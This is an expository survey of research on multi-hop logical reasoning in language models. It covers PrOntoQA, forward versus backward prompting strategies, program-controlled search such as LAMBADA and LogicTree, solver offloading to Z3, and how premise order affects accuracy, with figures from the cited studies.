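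In one of their examples, Alex is a zumpus and the question is whether Alex is hot. The model correctly derived that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. The premise "every dumpus is not hot" would have finished the proof, but the model continued up the hierarchy to vumpus and then numpus, where no further rule applied. It then made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses, which led back to zumpus, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered "True". A reader who noticed only the invented rule would miss that the model had already left the proof after dumpus.

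The model sometimes recovered from a misleading step, but the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

Premise order made a large difference on long problems. With five hops, accuracy fell to chance when the premises appeared in the reverse of proof order. Saparov and He suggest that proof order is easier because the model can follow the premises as listed, and later experiments have tested premise order more directly. In the fictional version of the reversed condition, 54.5% of the chains contained an acceptable proof by the lenient measure. Guessing would get about that many true-or-false answers right, but a model choosing at random at every fork would complete a five-hop proof much less often. The model was therefore still deducing, though not reliably enough to be useful.

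The model was much more accurate with real concepts in their correct relations than with fictional concepts, and its accuracy on this true content did not drop between 3 and 5 hops. It was slightly less accurate with false relations than with fictional ones. True content probably helps through recall, since a model that has already learned that cats are mammals can skip the hops in between.

Saparov and He tried two remedies on the hardest fictional condition, using 100 problems for each. First, they sampled 40 chains per problem, grouped those that expressed the same proof, and chose the group with the highest total score based on the model's own probabilities. This gave 56% acceptable proofs, compared with 54.5% before. Second, they included worked examples that made wrong steps and then backtracked, to teach the model to search, which gave 55%. A hundred problems are too few to detect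 an improvement of less than about ten points. In the sampled chains, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one on problems it got wrong, which suggests why choosing the most probable proof helped so little.

### Right answers and right proofs

Across the 48 experiments, answer accuracy correlated well with the lenient measure of proof accuracy but poorly with the strict one. The strict measure counts chains that skip a hop as failures, though they often still ended in the right answer. Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning ability, and that the strict measure may underestimate it.

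That conclusion is about averages on problems built to block an obvious shortcut, so a particular correct answer can still come after an unsound proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives an example from ProofWriter, another set of logic problems in simple English. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the right conclusion through a chain in which two steps introduced unsupported information and a third contradicted the premises.

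The gap can be much wider on other kinds of problem. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of statements of the form "A or B" and asked whether all the statements in a list could be true together. A model that answered yes also had to give an assignment of true and false that made them so. The study checked these assignments but did not grade the written steps. On one family of 10-statement problems where the answer was always yes, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly every time but gave a working assignment only 1.7% of the time. It was never right on 5-statement problems where the answer was no, so it was evidently answering yes to almost everything. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model did better, but on the 15-statement version its answer was right every time and its assignment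 only 55% of the time.

Even a perfect proof does not show that the model used it to reach its answer. The program checks only the text, so a model that wrote out all three hops about Max but based its answer on the word "no" would still get a full score.

Missing steps are equally hard to interpret. In the 5-hop fictional problems, 2.4% of steps skipped at least one hop, although every worked example spelled out each hop. The model may have computed the missing hop without writing it down, or it may have jumped to a conclusion that happened to follow. The same problem affects the completeness and strategy adherence scores that McGinness and Baumgartner gave chains in their prompting trials. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal computation.

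### Other rules of deduction

PrOntoQA needs only modus ponens. In 2023 Saparov and a larger group released an extension, PrOntoQA-OOD. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) describes it as covering a complete set of deduction rules, along with proofs that combine several of them. The extension adds proof by contradiction, in which the reasoner assumes the opposite of the claim and derives something impossible. This makes planning harder because the reasoner has to choose an assumption that is not among the premises.

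*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) used the extended problems to test a system in which a conventional program does the planning. The program explores the possible proofs one branch at a time and calls the language model only for small jobs, such as picking the rules that a fact could trigger, applying one rule, or checking whether the latest result settles the question. It keeps a list of everything derived so far and backtracks when a branch has no steps left to try.

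GPT-4o's proof accuracy was 83.0% with an ordinary chain of thought and 99.0% under the program's control. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 55.0% to 87.5%. This fits the planning diagnosis, since the models did far better once they no longer had to choose the next step. But the program also calls the model many more times and gives it an easier task on each call, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Extra calls alone probably don't explain the gain, because an earlier tree-search method that also uses many calls raised GPT-4o only to 86.5%.

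### Reasoning models

By 2025, reasoning models could solve problems of PrOntoQA's size. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 answered all 500 of the hardest 5-hop problems correctly. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 98.8% without a step-by-step prompt. The planning failure of 2022 no longer causes such models to answer incorrectly at this length.

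Their written steps scored much worse. Zhou and colleagues adapted the 2022 grades to check whether every step in a solution was valid, whether every step was atomic, and whether later steps used every conclusion. The last check replaces utility, which requires comparison with a known correct proof.

| Share of solutions (%) | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
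| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |

These figures come from an all-or-nothing grade, which is harsh on long solutions. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each step was valid and atomic, and it agreed with human checkers on just over 98% of 200 steps. A grader that misjudges 2% of steps would wrongly fault about a third of flawless 20-step solutions. Such errors could explain some of the low scores, but not a score of 13.1%. Zhou and colleagues also required a strict output format, so they were probably grading a written-up solution instead of the long reasoning that R1 produces first.

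The relevance grade relates most directly to planning, and R1 did worse on it than GPT-4o. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small Llama model on correct proofs in ordinary English, the share of its solutions with only valid steps rose from 4.5% to 40.9%, but the share with only relevant steps fell from 17.4% to 8.5%.

Models can take irrelevant steps and still reach the right answer. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, added irrelevant premises to math word problems, including some that could be combined into further irrelevant conclusions. R1's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 97.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 65.0% to 41.0%, compared with 52.4% on equally long problems in which every premise mattered. When about half the premises were irrelevant, so were about half the statements in correct solutions by Llama and a small Qwen model.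 The models took more irrelevant steps when the irrelevant premises mentioned the same person or object as the question, which suggests that they chose steps partly by matching words. R1 didn't keep to the format needed for the same measurement, so its rate of irrelevant steps is less certain.

A failure more like the one from 2022 reappears when a model has to look much further ahead. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of rules, a starting fact and a goal, and asked only for the next step of the proof. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how many steps ahead a reasoner must search to know which branch to take. In the Max problem, a reasoner at "Max is a tumpus" has two branches and a lookahead of two.

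R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini chose well on easy problems and stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the ordinary models did. Their accuracy began to collapse somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64. It settled near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, about what guessing would produce. The larger o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, was also near chance. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, so those limits don't explain the result.

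Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's chains on an equivalent task, finding a path through a network of numbered points, in which R1 had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 missed a necessary link partway along. In the other 5, it missed one of the branches at the start and then continued correctly down the wrong branch. This resembles the 2022 failure, in which sound steps followed a wrong turn. The cause looks different, because R1 missed a link in a very long list, whereas InstructGPT picked the wrong premise from a handful. These networks also had lookaheads of at least 300, so the same slips may not explain the collapse that began at lookaheads between 10 and 64.

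*Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) counts a written proof as correct only if the whole proof is correct. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on ProofWriter problems where every goal was provable and the proofs had to be at least three levels deep. Given worked examples, the model produced a correct proof 79.6% of the time. Its correct proofs contained few wasted steps, with an efficiency of 94.3%, where 100% means no longer than the shortest possible proof.

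Opedal and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate A\*, a search method that explores the most promising steps first. Its accuracy on the same problems rose from almost zero to as much as 93.5% after further reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct proofs gave the highest accuracy, while also rewarding short or well-directed searches gave more efficient proofs. A small model can therefore learn this kind of planning, at least on problems like those it trained on. None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026, so they don't show how far ahead those models can plan before they start to fail.

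## Prompting a model to reason forward or backward

In the planning failures of 2022, the model reasoned forward from the facts, taking valid steps without identifying which ones led toward the question. Reasoning backward from the question should avoid many of these irrelevant steps, and designers of automated theorem provers have relied on it for decades. It is less clear that a prompt can give a language model the same advantage, partly because a model told to reason backward may not do so.

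### The cost of each direction

The better direction depends on how the rules branch. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, give a three-hop problem that makes a convenient example. Alex is a sheep and a vertebrate, and the question is whether Alex is luminous. There are 15 rules, condensed here:

- Sheep are sunny, felines and mammals.
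- Felines are aggressive, snakes and carnivores.
- Snakes are luminous, cats and animals.
- Carnivores are opaque, mammals are floral, and animals are fast.
- Vertebrates are cows and are not feisty.
- Dogs are not luminous.

Every rule except the one about dogs eventually applies to Alex, so a forward search that runs to the end derives 14 new facts. Only three of them are needed for the answer: Alex is a feline, a snake and luminous. A search that stops at the answer does less work, but how much less depends on the order in which it happens to try the rules. It reaches "luminous" with its 7th new fact if it follows the order of the original problem, and with its 13th if it reverses that order.

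Backward search starts from the two rules about being luminous. The rule about dogs is a dead end, because no premise makes Alex a dog. The rule about snakes leads back to felines and then to sheep, and Alex is a sheep. The search checks four rules in total.

The Max problem would favor forward search if we removed the rule about dumpuses and added four others: zumpuses and yumpuses are tumpuses, and vumpuses and numpuses are lorpuses. Forward search would derive exactly the three facts in the proof, since no other rule would apply to Max. Backward search might have to look at all seven rules, four of which are dead ends.

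Suppose that *b* rules apply to each fact, *k* rules lead to each goal, and the proof has *d* hops. If the branches never rejoin, forward search derives up to b + b² + … + bᵈ facts, and backward search considers up to k + k² + … + kᵈ goals. With b = 3, k = 1 and d = 5, that is up to 363 facts compared with 5 goals. Forward search never derives that many facts in PrOntoQA problems. Each rule has a single condition and each question concerns one individual, so the search can't derive more facts than there are rules. Rules with several conditions, such as "rough, cold people are blue", are harder for a forward reasoner because it has to find a combination of facts that satisfies every condition.

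### A program that reasons backward

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, had a conventional program run the backward search. It called a language model, the largest version of Google's PaLM, for four small jobs:

1. Fact checking: the model picks the fact most relevant to the current goal and judges whether it proves or disproves the goal. If neither, it gets one more try with another fact.
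2. Rule selection: the model works out what each rule concludes and picks the rules whose conclusions match the goal.
3. Goal decomposition: the model turns the conditions of a chosen rule into new goals.
4. Sign agreement: the model checks whether the rule's conclusion and the goal are both positive or both negative.

In the Max problem, the goal is "Max is red", and these calls lead back through lorpus and tumpus to the given fact that Max is a wumpus. The conclusion of the lorpus rule is "not red", which contradicts the goal, so the program returns "disproved". When several rules match a goal, the program tries the shortest first and moves on to the next if that rule fails. If it runs out of rules or reaches a set depth, it returns "unknown".

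LAMBADA was much more accurate than an ordinary few-shot chain of thought from the same model. In relative terms, its accuracy was 44% higher on ProofWriter problems of up to five hops with "unknown" as a possible answer, 37% higher on 5-hop PrOntoQA problems with fictional concepts, and 43% higher on ParaRules, a version of ProofWriter that crowdworkers had reworded.

Ordinary chains of thought stayed competitive on ProofWriter problems where every claim could be either proved or disproved. Kazemi and colleagues read 50 of the chains that ended in a correct answer to a 5-hop problem. Only 28% contained a correct proof, whereas LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct. In 48% of the chains, the main error was an invented fact or rule, which in most cases gave the model a shortcut to the right answer.

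These results don't show how much the backward direction contributed, because LAMBADA also breaks the problem into small calls and leaves the backtracking to a program. LogicTree, described earlier, did the same while working forward from the facts, and also produced far more correct proofs than an ordinary chain. The models and problems were different, but program control evidently helps in either direction.

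Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with Selection-Inference, a forward system that calls the model repeatedly to choose some premises and draw one conclusion from them. LAMBADA was more than twice as accurate on the 5-hop PrOntoQA problems, and on ProofWriter it needed about a twelfth as many calls at the greatest depth. Selection-Inference became less reliable as it derived more facts, and it often repeated conclusions. When it wrongly gave up on a ProofWriter problem, its five conclusions were all different only 29% of the time. A program could filter out such repeats, so this is partly a weakness of Selection-Inference and not of forward reasoning in general.

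In a side experiment that came closer to isolating direction, Kazemi and colleagues went back to a single call with worked examples, but wrote each example's proof from the goal back to the premises. Forward and backward chains reached about the same accuracy, with forward chains doing better when "unknown" was a possible answer and backward chains doing better otherwise. However, the backward chains contained far fewer correct proofs. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the model was relying more on accidental patterns in the problems. Another possible reason is that the model has to choose a rule before establishing that it leads to a proof, and in a single pass no program makes it backtrack. Writing proofs backward was therefore not enough to reproduce LAMBADA's gains.

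### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2023), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combined the two directions. The model first breaks the question into simpler ones, then answers them in order, with its earlier answers available at each step. In one worked example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. This breaks down into how many apples Anna has (2 + 5 = 7) and how many they have together (5 + 7 = 12). Zhou and colleagues describe this as top-down decomposition followed by bottom-up solution. The magic-set method combines the directions in the same order.

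They compared it with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. In SCAN, the model has to turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. DROP contains questions about numbers in a passage of text.

| Task | Ordinary chain (%) | Least-to-most (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
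| SCAN, long commands | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| DROP, football passages | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| DROP, other passages | 74.8 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1 | 45.2 |

The advantage was largest when a problem was longer than the worked examples and easy to break down. A list of 12 words can be broken down into progressively longer lists, each adding one letter to the answer. Grade-school math problems have no such fixed breakdown, and the overall gain there was only 1.5 percentage points. On two-step math problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.7% to 74.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the GSM8K problems it had missed once a person supplied the breakdown, so finding the breakdown was the hard part. They also report that a prompt for breaking down math problems doesn't carry over to commonsense questions.

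The two prompts in the last-letter comparison differ in more than direction. In the least-to-most prompt, the solution for three words starts from the finished answer for two, whereas the ordinary chain starts over each time. Reusing earlier answers may explain much of the gain. The prompt's extra length probably explains little of it, since an ordinary chain with eight worked examples still reached only 38.4% on 12-word lists.

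### Six prompts on the same kind of problem

McGinness and Baumgartner tested whether a single prompt could teach a model to reason in a given direction. They ran the same trials on leading models from December 2023, late summer 2024 and June 2025.

McGinness and Baumgartner used each prompt with 300 PrOntoQA problems, 100 each of one, two and three hops. The rules were false in the real world ("each sheep is a feline"), and the problems included distractors, a combination that Saparov and He had not tested. In a preliminary test without instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 99% when the rules were true, 69% when they were false, and 49% when they were false and the problems included distractors.

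The six prompts were:

1. No instruction: the problem and the question alone.
2. Zero-shot: an instruction to explain the reasoning step by step.
3. One-shot: the same instruction with one solved problem, about whether a cat called Whiskers swims.
4. Bottom-up: directions for forward reasoning, in which the model applies every rule it can until the facts settle the question.
5. Top-down: directions for backward reasoning. The prompt stresses keeping track of "not" and suggests starting again after a dead end.
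6. Magic set: directions for the magic-set method.

A program took the last "True" or "False" in each response as the answer and counted an unclear answer as "False". A model that declined to answer therefore had about a 50% chance of being marked right. McGinness and Baumgartner rechecked by hand the answers the program had marked wrong, but apparently not those it had marked right, so any remaining scoring errors probably raise the models' scores.

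The accuracy figures below come from the September 2025 paper, rounded to whole percentages. A dash means that the paper reports no result.

| Accuracy (%) | No instruction | Zero-shot | One-shot | Bottom-up | Top-down | Magic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 47 | 65 | 66 | 69 | 56 | 64 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83 | 75 | 94 | 95 | 99 | 94 |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | 48 | 41 | 74 | 72 | 56 | 77 |
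| GPT-4o (2024) | 93 | 93 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 83 | 84 | 85 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73 | 86 | 92 | 98 | 93 | 91 |
| o3 (2025) | 97 | 91 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94 | 96 | 92 | 97 | 97 | – |

To see which scores could come from guessing, McGinness and Baumgartner used the Wilson score interval. For a proportion p measured on n problems, its limits are

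p± = [np + Z²/2 ± Z√(np(1 − p) + Z²/4)] / (n + Z²).

They set Z = 3, which corresponds to 99.7% confidence. For guessing, p = 0.5 and n = 300, so the middle of the interval is (150 + 4.5)/309 = 0.5 and the margin is 3√77.25/309 = 0.085. Any score between 41.5% and 58.5% is therefore compatible with guessing. GPT-3.5 and the 2023 Gemini scored in that range both without instructions and with the top-down prompt.

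The next table covers the written steps. The first number is completeness, the percentage of responses that contain every step the proof needs. The number after the slash is strategy adherence, the percentage in which those steps also follow the order the prompt specified. The checking program allows extra steps between the required ones.

| Completeness / adherence (%) | No instruction | Zero-shot | One-shot | Bottom-up | Top-down | Magic set |
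|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 68 | 77 | 61 / 56 | 66 / 45 | 72 / 71 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 92 | 95 | 96 / 94 | 96 / 46 | 99 / 96 |
| Gemini Pro | 0 | 88 | 60 | 67 / 59 | 72 / 48 | 71 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 93 | 99 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 72 | 94 / 94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 83 | 91 | 97 / 96 | 96 / 79 | 94 / 93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60 | 80 | 95 | 97 / 97 | 90 / 68 | 91 / 87 |
| o3 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 | – | – |
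| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 | – |

The September paper describes these figures as shares of the correct answers, but they look like shares of all completed trials. GPT-4 got 296 top-down problems right, and its reported adherence of 45.7% matches 137 out of 300 but no whole number out of 296. The difference is negligible for accurate models but could be large for GPT-3.5 and the 2023 Gemini.

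The last table gives the average number of tokens in a response.

| Tokens written | No instruction | Zero-shot | One-shot | Bottom-up | Top-down | Magic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 462 | 443 | 542 | 581 | 366 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 123 | 92 | 311 | 250 | 371 |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 288 | 110 | 388 | 350 | 402 |
| GPT-4o | 300 | 430 | 397 | 706 | 437 | 597 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 316 | 411 | 255 | 455 | 418 | 494 |
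| Llama 3.1 405B | 88 | 271 | 206 | 423 | 386 | 445 |
| o3 | 891 | 1,055 | 912 | 1,295 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 214 | 700 | 510 | 1,262 | 1,019 | 2,113 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,812 | 1,990 | 1,790 | 2,025 | 2,180 | – |

### What the strategy prompts changed

GPT-4 scored 83% while writing almost nothing, although its accuracy fell from 94% on one-hop problems to 71% on three-hop ones. A plain request for steps gave 75%, a drop within the variation between sets of problems. One worked example raised accuracy to 94%, the bottom-up prompt gave 95%, and the top-down prompt gave 98.7%, the best result of 2023.

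Fewer than half of GPT-4's top-down responses followed the backward order, so its 98.7% accuracy with that prompt doesn't show that it reasoned best backward. Nearly all the responses contained the necessary steps, so in many cases it must have written them in some other order. Measuring the effect of backward reasoning itself would require comparing the responses that followed the order with those that didn't, and the papers don't report accuracy separately for the two groups. The top-down prompt's lead over the bottom-up prompt is also small, at 4 errors against 15. The difference is probably not just chance, but it falls short of the 99.7% standard that McGinness and Baumgartner set for guessing.

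The top-down prompt clearly hurt the weaker models of 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 69% with the bottom-up prompt and 56% with the top-down one, while Gemini dropped from 72% to 56%. In their first study, McGinness and Baumgartner suggest that forward reasoning suits language models because each step adds a written fact to build on. Backward reasoning requires the model to remember which routes it has tried and to back out of dead ends. This explanation fits the adherence figures, which were lower for the top-down prompt than for the bottom-up one in every model of 2023 and 2024.

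The first study also measured the share of facts in each response that the proof needed. Among GPT-4's correct answers, the average was 43% with the bottom-up prompt, 62% with the top-down prompt and 55% with the magic-set prompt. The bottom-up prompt also had the lowest share in GPT-3.5 and Gemini, as expected from the Alex example, because applying every rule produces many facts the proof doesn't need. Top-down responses were shorter than bottom-up ones in six of the eight models tested with both, but the savings were modest for most models. GPT-4o's responses were 38% shorter, while Claude's and Llama's were less than 10% shorter. GPT-4's one-shot responses were shorter still, and the proof needed 71% of their facts, so a forward chain doesn't have to be wasteful unless the prompt tells the model to apply every rule.

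The gains may have another explanation. Claude 3 Opus scored 85% with one worked example and between 94% and 97% with each of the three strategies. Because the improvement hardly depended on the strategy, it probably came from something the prompts share. All three define facts and rules, explain how to match them, and tell the model to keep going until it has an answer. They are also several hundred tokens longer than the zero-shot prompt. The trials did not include an equally detailed prompt that left the direction open, so their results don't separate the effect of direction from the effect of careful instructions.

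The one-shot prompt also favors one direction, because its example is a forward proof. The example starts from the fact that Whiskers is a cat, infers that Whiskers is a bird, and concludes that Whiskers doesn't swim. Comparing the one-shot and bottom-up prompts therefore compares two ways of asking for forward reasoning. No one-shot prompt had a backward example. Kazemi and colleagues' side experiment has the better design on this point.

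McGinness and Baumgartner tried between two and ten prompts for each condition in the first study and kept the most accurate one. A condition with ten prompts was more likely to score well by chance than one with two, which matters when the leading conditions are only a few points apart. They reused the chosen prompts on later models, so any tuning was to the models of 2023.

The first study reported that correct reasoning and correct answers were only weakly related, with correlations below 0.3 for all three 2023 models and near zero in half of the cases, which McGinness and Baumgartner called alarming. This may be partly because GPT-4 gave so few wrong answers with these prompts that its correctness varied little, and because counting unclear answers as "False" adds noise. In the 2024 models, McGinness and Baumgartner found weak to medium positive correlations.

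### Gaps and disagreements in the figures

Connection errors, limits on response length and the researchers' limited resources left some of the 2025 trials unfinished. The paper has no top-down or magic-set results for o3, whose perfect bottom-up score is based on 123 problems. The Wilson interval for 123 out of 123 runs from 93% to 100%, so that score is not clearly better than GPT-4's 95%. If longer responses were more likely to be cut off, the missing trials may have been harder than the rest.

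The first two papers give 62% for the 2023 Gemini model with the zero-shot prompt, but the September 2025 paper gives 40.7%. The lower figure would be slightly below the range for guessing, which is strange for a true-or-false test and may point to a scoring problem. The September paper also gives two figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro without instructions, 98.7% in its main results and 89.7% in a check on the training data. One may be a typo with two digits swapped.

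Adherence scores depend on how adherence is checked. In May 2025, McGinness and Baumgartner reported that Claude 3 Opus rarely followed the bottom-up order because it listed the rules before the facts, even though the bottom-up prompt asks for that listing. In September, after reviewing 835 responses by hand and writing 118 text patterns to recognize different phrasings, they reported a score of 96% for the same model.

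In their May 2025 paper, McGinness and Baumgartner also claimed that progress in reasoning had stalled. No 2024 model was significantly better than GPT-4 when the prompt included an example or a strategy. The newer models did improve when given only the question, which McGinness and Baumgartner attributed to the models writing out chains of thought without being asked. However, GPT-4 had already scored between 94% and 99% with an example or a strategy, which left little room for improvement. In a footnote, they cited OpenAI's o1 as more evidence that future gains would come from prompting.

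McGinness and Baumgartner superseded this claim in their own September paper, which describes the arrival of reasoning models as a paradigm shift and reports near-perfect scores for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether Gemini had seen the problems in training, they replaced the names in the generator with new ones, such as "angel" for "animal". It still scored at least 99% with all four prompts. These models also followed the order of reasoning in the prompt almost every time. But three-hop problems are now too easy to show whether the direction of reasoning affects these models' accuracy.

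### Leaving the search to a solver

In one comparison in the September paper, the direction of the prompt doesn't matter because the language model does no deduction. A small model translates each sentence into a fixed form, such as "For all x, if x is a Sheep, then x is a Feline". A conventional program then turns these translations into logical formulas and passes them to the theorem prover Z3.

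McGinness and Baumgartner added a check for bad translations, running Z3 once with the question and once with its negation. If the premises are consistent and settle the question, exactly one of the two can be true alongside them. If Z3 gave the same result both times, the translation had to be faulty, and they gave the model a chance to repair it. The check misses a wrong translation that still gives a definite answer, such as one that drops a "not".

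Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion) both scored 100% with three example translations and the repair step, and Falcon 3 (10 billion) scored 99.7%. With one example, they scored between 98% and 100%. When the names in the problems changed, Phi-4 and Gemma stayed above 99%, but Falcon fell to 93%, which suggests some of its accuracy came from familiarity with the original problems.

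Solving each problem also took little computation. A model performs roughly 2Nn arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in use and n is the total number of tokens read and written. Phi-4 handled about 1,900 tokens per problem, most of them in the prompt, so it needed about 2 × 14 billion × 1,900 ≈ 53 trillion operations. DeepSeek-R1 needed about 150 to 210 trillion, and Llama 3.1 405B between 170 and 760 trillion. R1 often used fewer operations than Llama despite writing far more tokens, because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. Z3 itself solved each problem in 1 to 10 milliseconds.

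This agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding that running a formal plan in other software usually works better than having the model work through it. But the setting was unusually favorable, because PrOntoQA's sentences come from a few templates and the translation prompt lists the mistakes models most often make with them. Ordinary prose would be much harder to translate.

### Training a model to choose a direction

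Models can also be trained, rather than prompted, to reason in a given direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Constructing Reverse Thinking* that reasoning models reason forward by default. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite math problems to call for backward reasoning, for instance by giving the answer and asking for one of the original conditions, and then write backward solutions. They trained a model on these and on forward solutions to open each chain with a tag marking its direction. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a suitable choice of tag, a correct answer and, among correct answers, a shorter chain.

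The largest model they trained, based on Qwen3-14B, chose the backward direction for 12% of GSM8K problems, 30% of MATH-500 and 22% of AIME. On a set of 300 problems built to require backward reasoning, it chose that direction 79% of the time. The tag shows which direction the model declared, but the steps may not follow it, as GPT-4's top-down responses illustrate.

Training raised average accuracy over four test sets only slightly, from 87.4% to 87.9%. Liu and colleagues also selected 171 problems from the public sets that they judged easier to solve backward. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.9% on those from GSM8K, from 91.3% to 93.8% on those from MATH-500, and from 58.3% to 66.7% on those from AIME. The percentages imply groups of 79, 80 and 12 problems, so the original model solved 153 of the 171 and the trained model solved 158. Responses became 31% shorter on average, but the reward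 favored short correct answers whether the model reasoned forward or backward. Without a model trained the same way on forward solutions alone, it is hard to say how much of the change in accuracy or length came from reasoning backward.

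## Changing the order of premises, steps and answer

The prompts in the previous section specified which way a model should reason. Researchers have also left that choice to the model and changed the order of the premises in the question, of the steps in a finished chain, or of the chain and the answer, while keeping the correct answer the same. The effects on accuracy differ widely, largely because a model can draw on any part of a text it is reading but only on the words that came before when it is writing.

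### Measuring how far a list is from proof order

Saparov and He found that reversing the premises of a five-hop PrOntoQA problem cut accuracy to chance. To study orders between those two extremes, researchers need a measure of disorder. A common one is Kendall's tau (τ), which compares two orderings of the same n items pair by pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them stand in the same order in both lists and D stand in opposite orders, then

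τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Identical lists give τ = 1, and a complete reversal gives τ = −1.

Suppose that Max is a zumpus, and that the proof that he is not red needs four rules, in this order:

1. Every zumpus is a wumpus.
2. Every wumpus is a tumpus.
3. Every tumpus is a lorpus.
4. No lorpus is red.

If the problem lists them as 2, 4, 1, 3, three pairs agree with the proof (2 before 3, 2 before 4, and 1 before 3) and three disagree (2 before 1, 4 before 1, and 4 before 3), so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Swapping only the first two rules of the proof's order would give (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The most disordered lists are those with τ near zero, because a list with τ = −1 is in exact reverse order and a reader could follow it from the bottom up.

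### Premise order in the models of 2024

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, wrote logic problems with made-up words and rules such as "If kere and wope, then fum". The proofs needed 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number of rules. They listed the rules of each problem in five orders, from τ = 1 to τ = −1, and put the facts after them. The conclusion always followed from the premises, and an answer counted as correct only if the model wrote a valid proof, so a model could not succeed by guessing as it could on a true-or-false test.

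These are the results for 12-rule proofs with no distractors:

| Correct proofs (%) | τ = 1 (proof order) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best with the premises in proof order, but other orders affected them differently. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from proof order. GPT-4-turbo did worst with the mildest shuffle, and on most problem lengths it did better with a full reversal than a partial reversal. Chen and colleagues note that a reversed list suits backward reasoning, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether GPT-4-turbo's proofs ran backward.

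The effect of order depended on the length of the proof. On four-rule proofs, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in any order. The weaker models became sensitive to order on much shorter proofs than GPT-4-turbo did, and at some lengths their accuracy fell from over 65% in proof order to below 25% in another order.

The errors suggest that models tended to use the rules in the order listed. If the next rule didn't apply yet, they often made up a fact so that it would. In the Max problem, a model that started with "no lorpus is red" would have to assert that Max is a lorpus before it had any grounds to. PaLM 2-L invented a fact in 8.5% of problems when the rules were in proof order and in 30.0% when they were reversed. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 1.5% in proof order to between 10% and 12.5% in the other orders. GPT-3.5-turbo more often reported, wrongly, that the conclusion could not be proved.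 It did this in 24.5% of problems in proof order and about 50% to 55% of the shuffled ones.

Models can also make mistakes on long prompts because they overlook material in the middle. To test for this, Chen and colleagues added 10 distractors and placed the useful rules as a block at the beginning, middle or end. PaLM 2-L's accuracy on eight-rule proofs in proof order stayed at 67% or 68%, so the block's position made little difference.

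Proof order may also help because it reveals the proof. When a list has no distractors and follows the proof, a model can apply the rules in sequence without searching. Shuffling the list adds the need to plan, which InstructGPT did poorly in 2022. The losses therefore reflect both the unfamiliar order and the ordinary difficulty of searching, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

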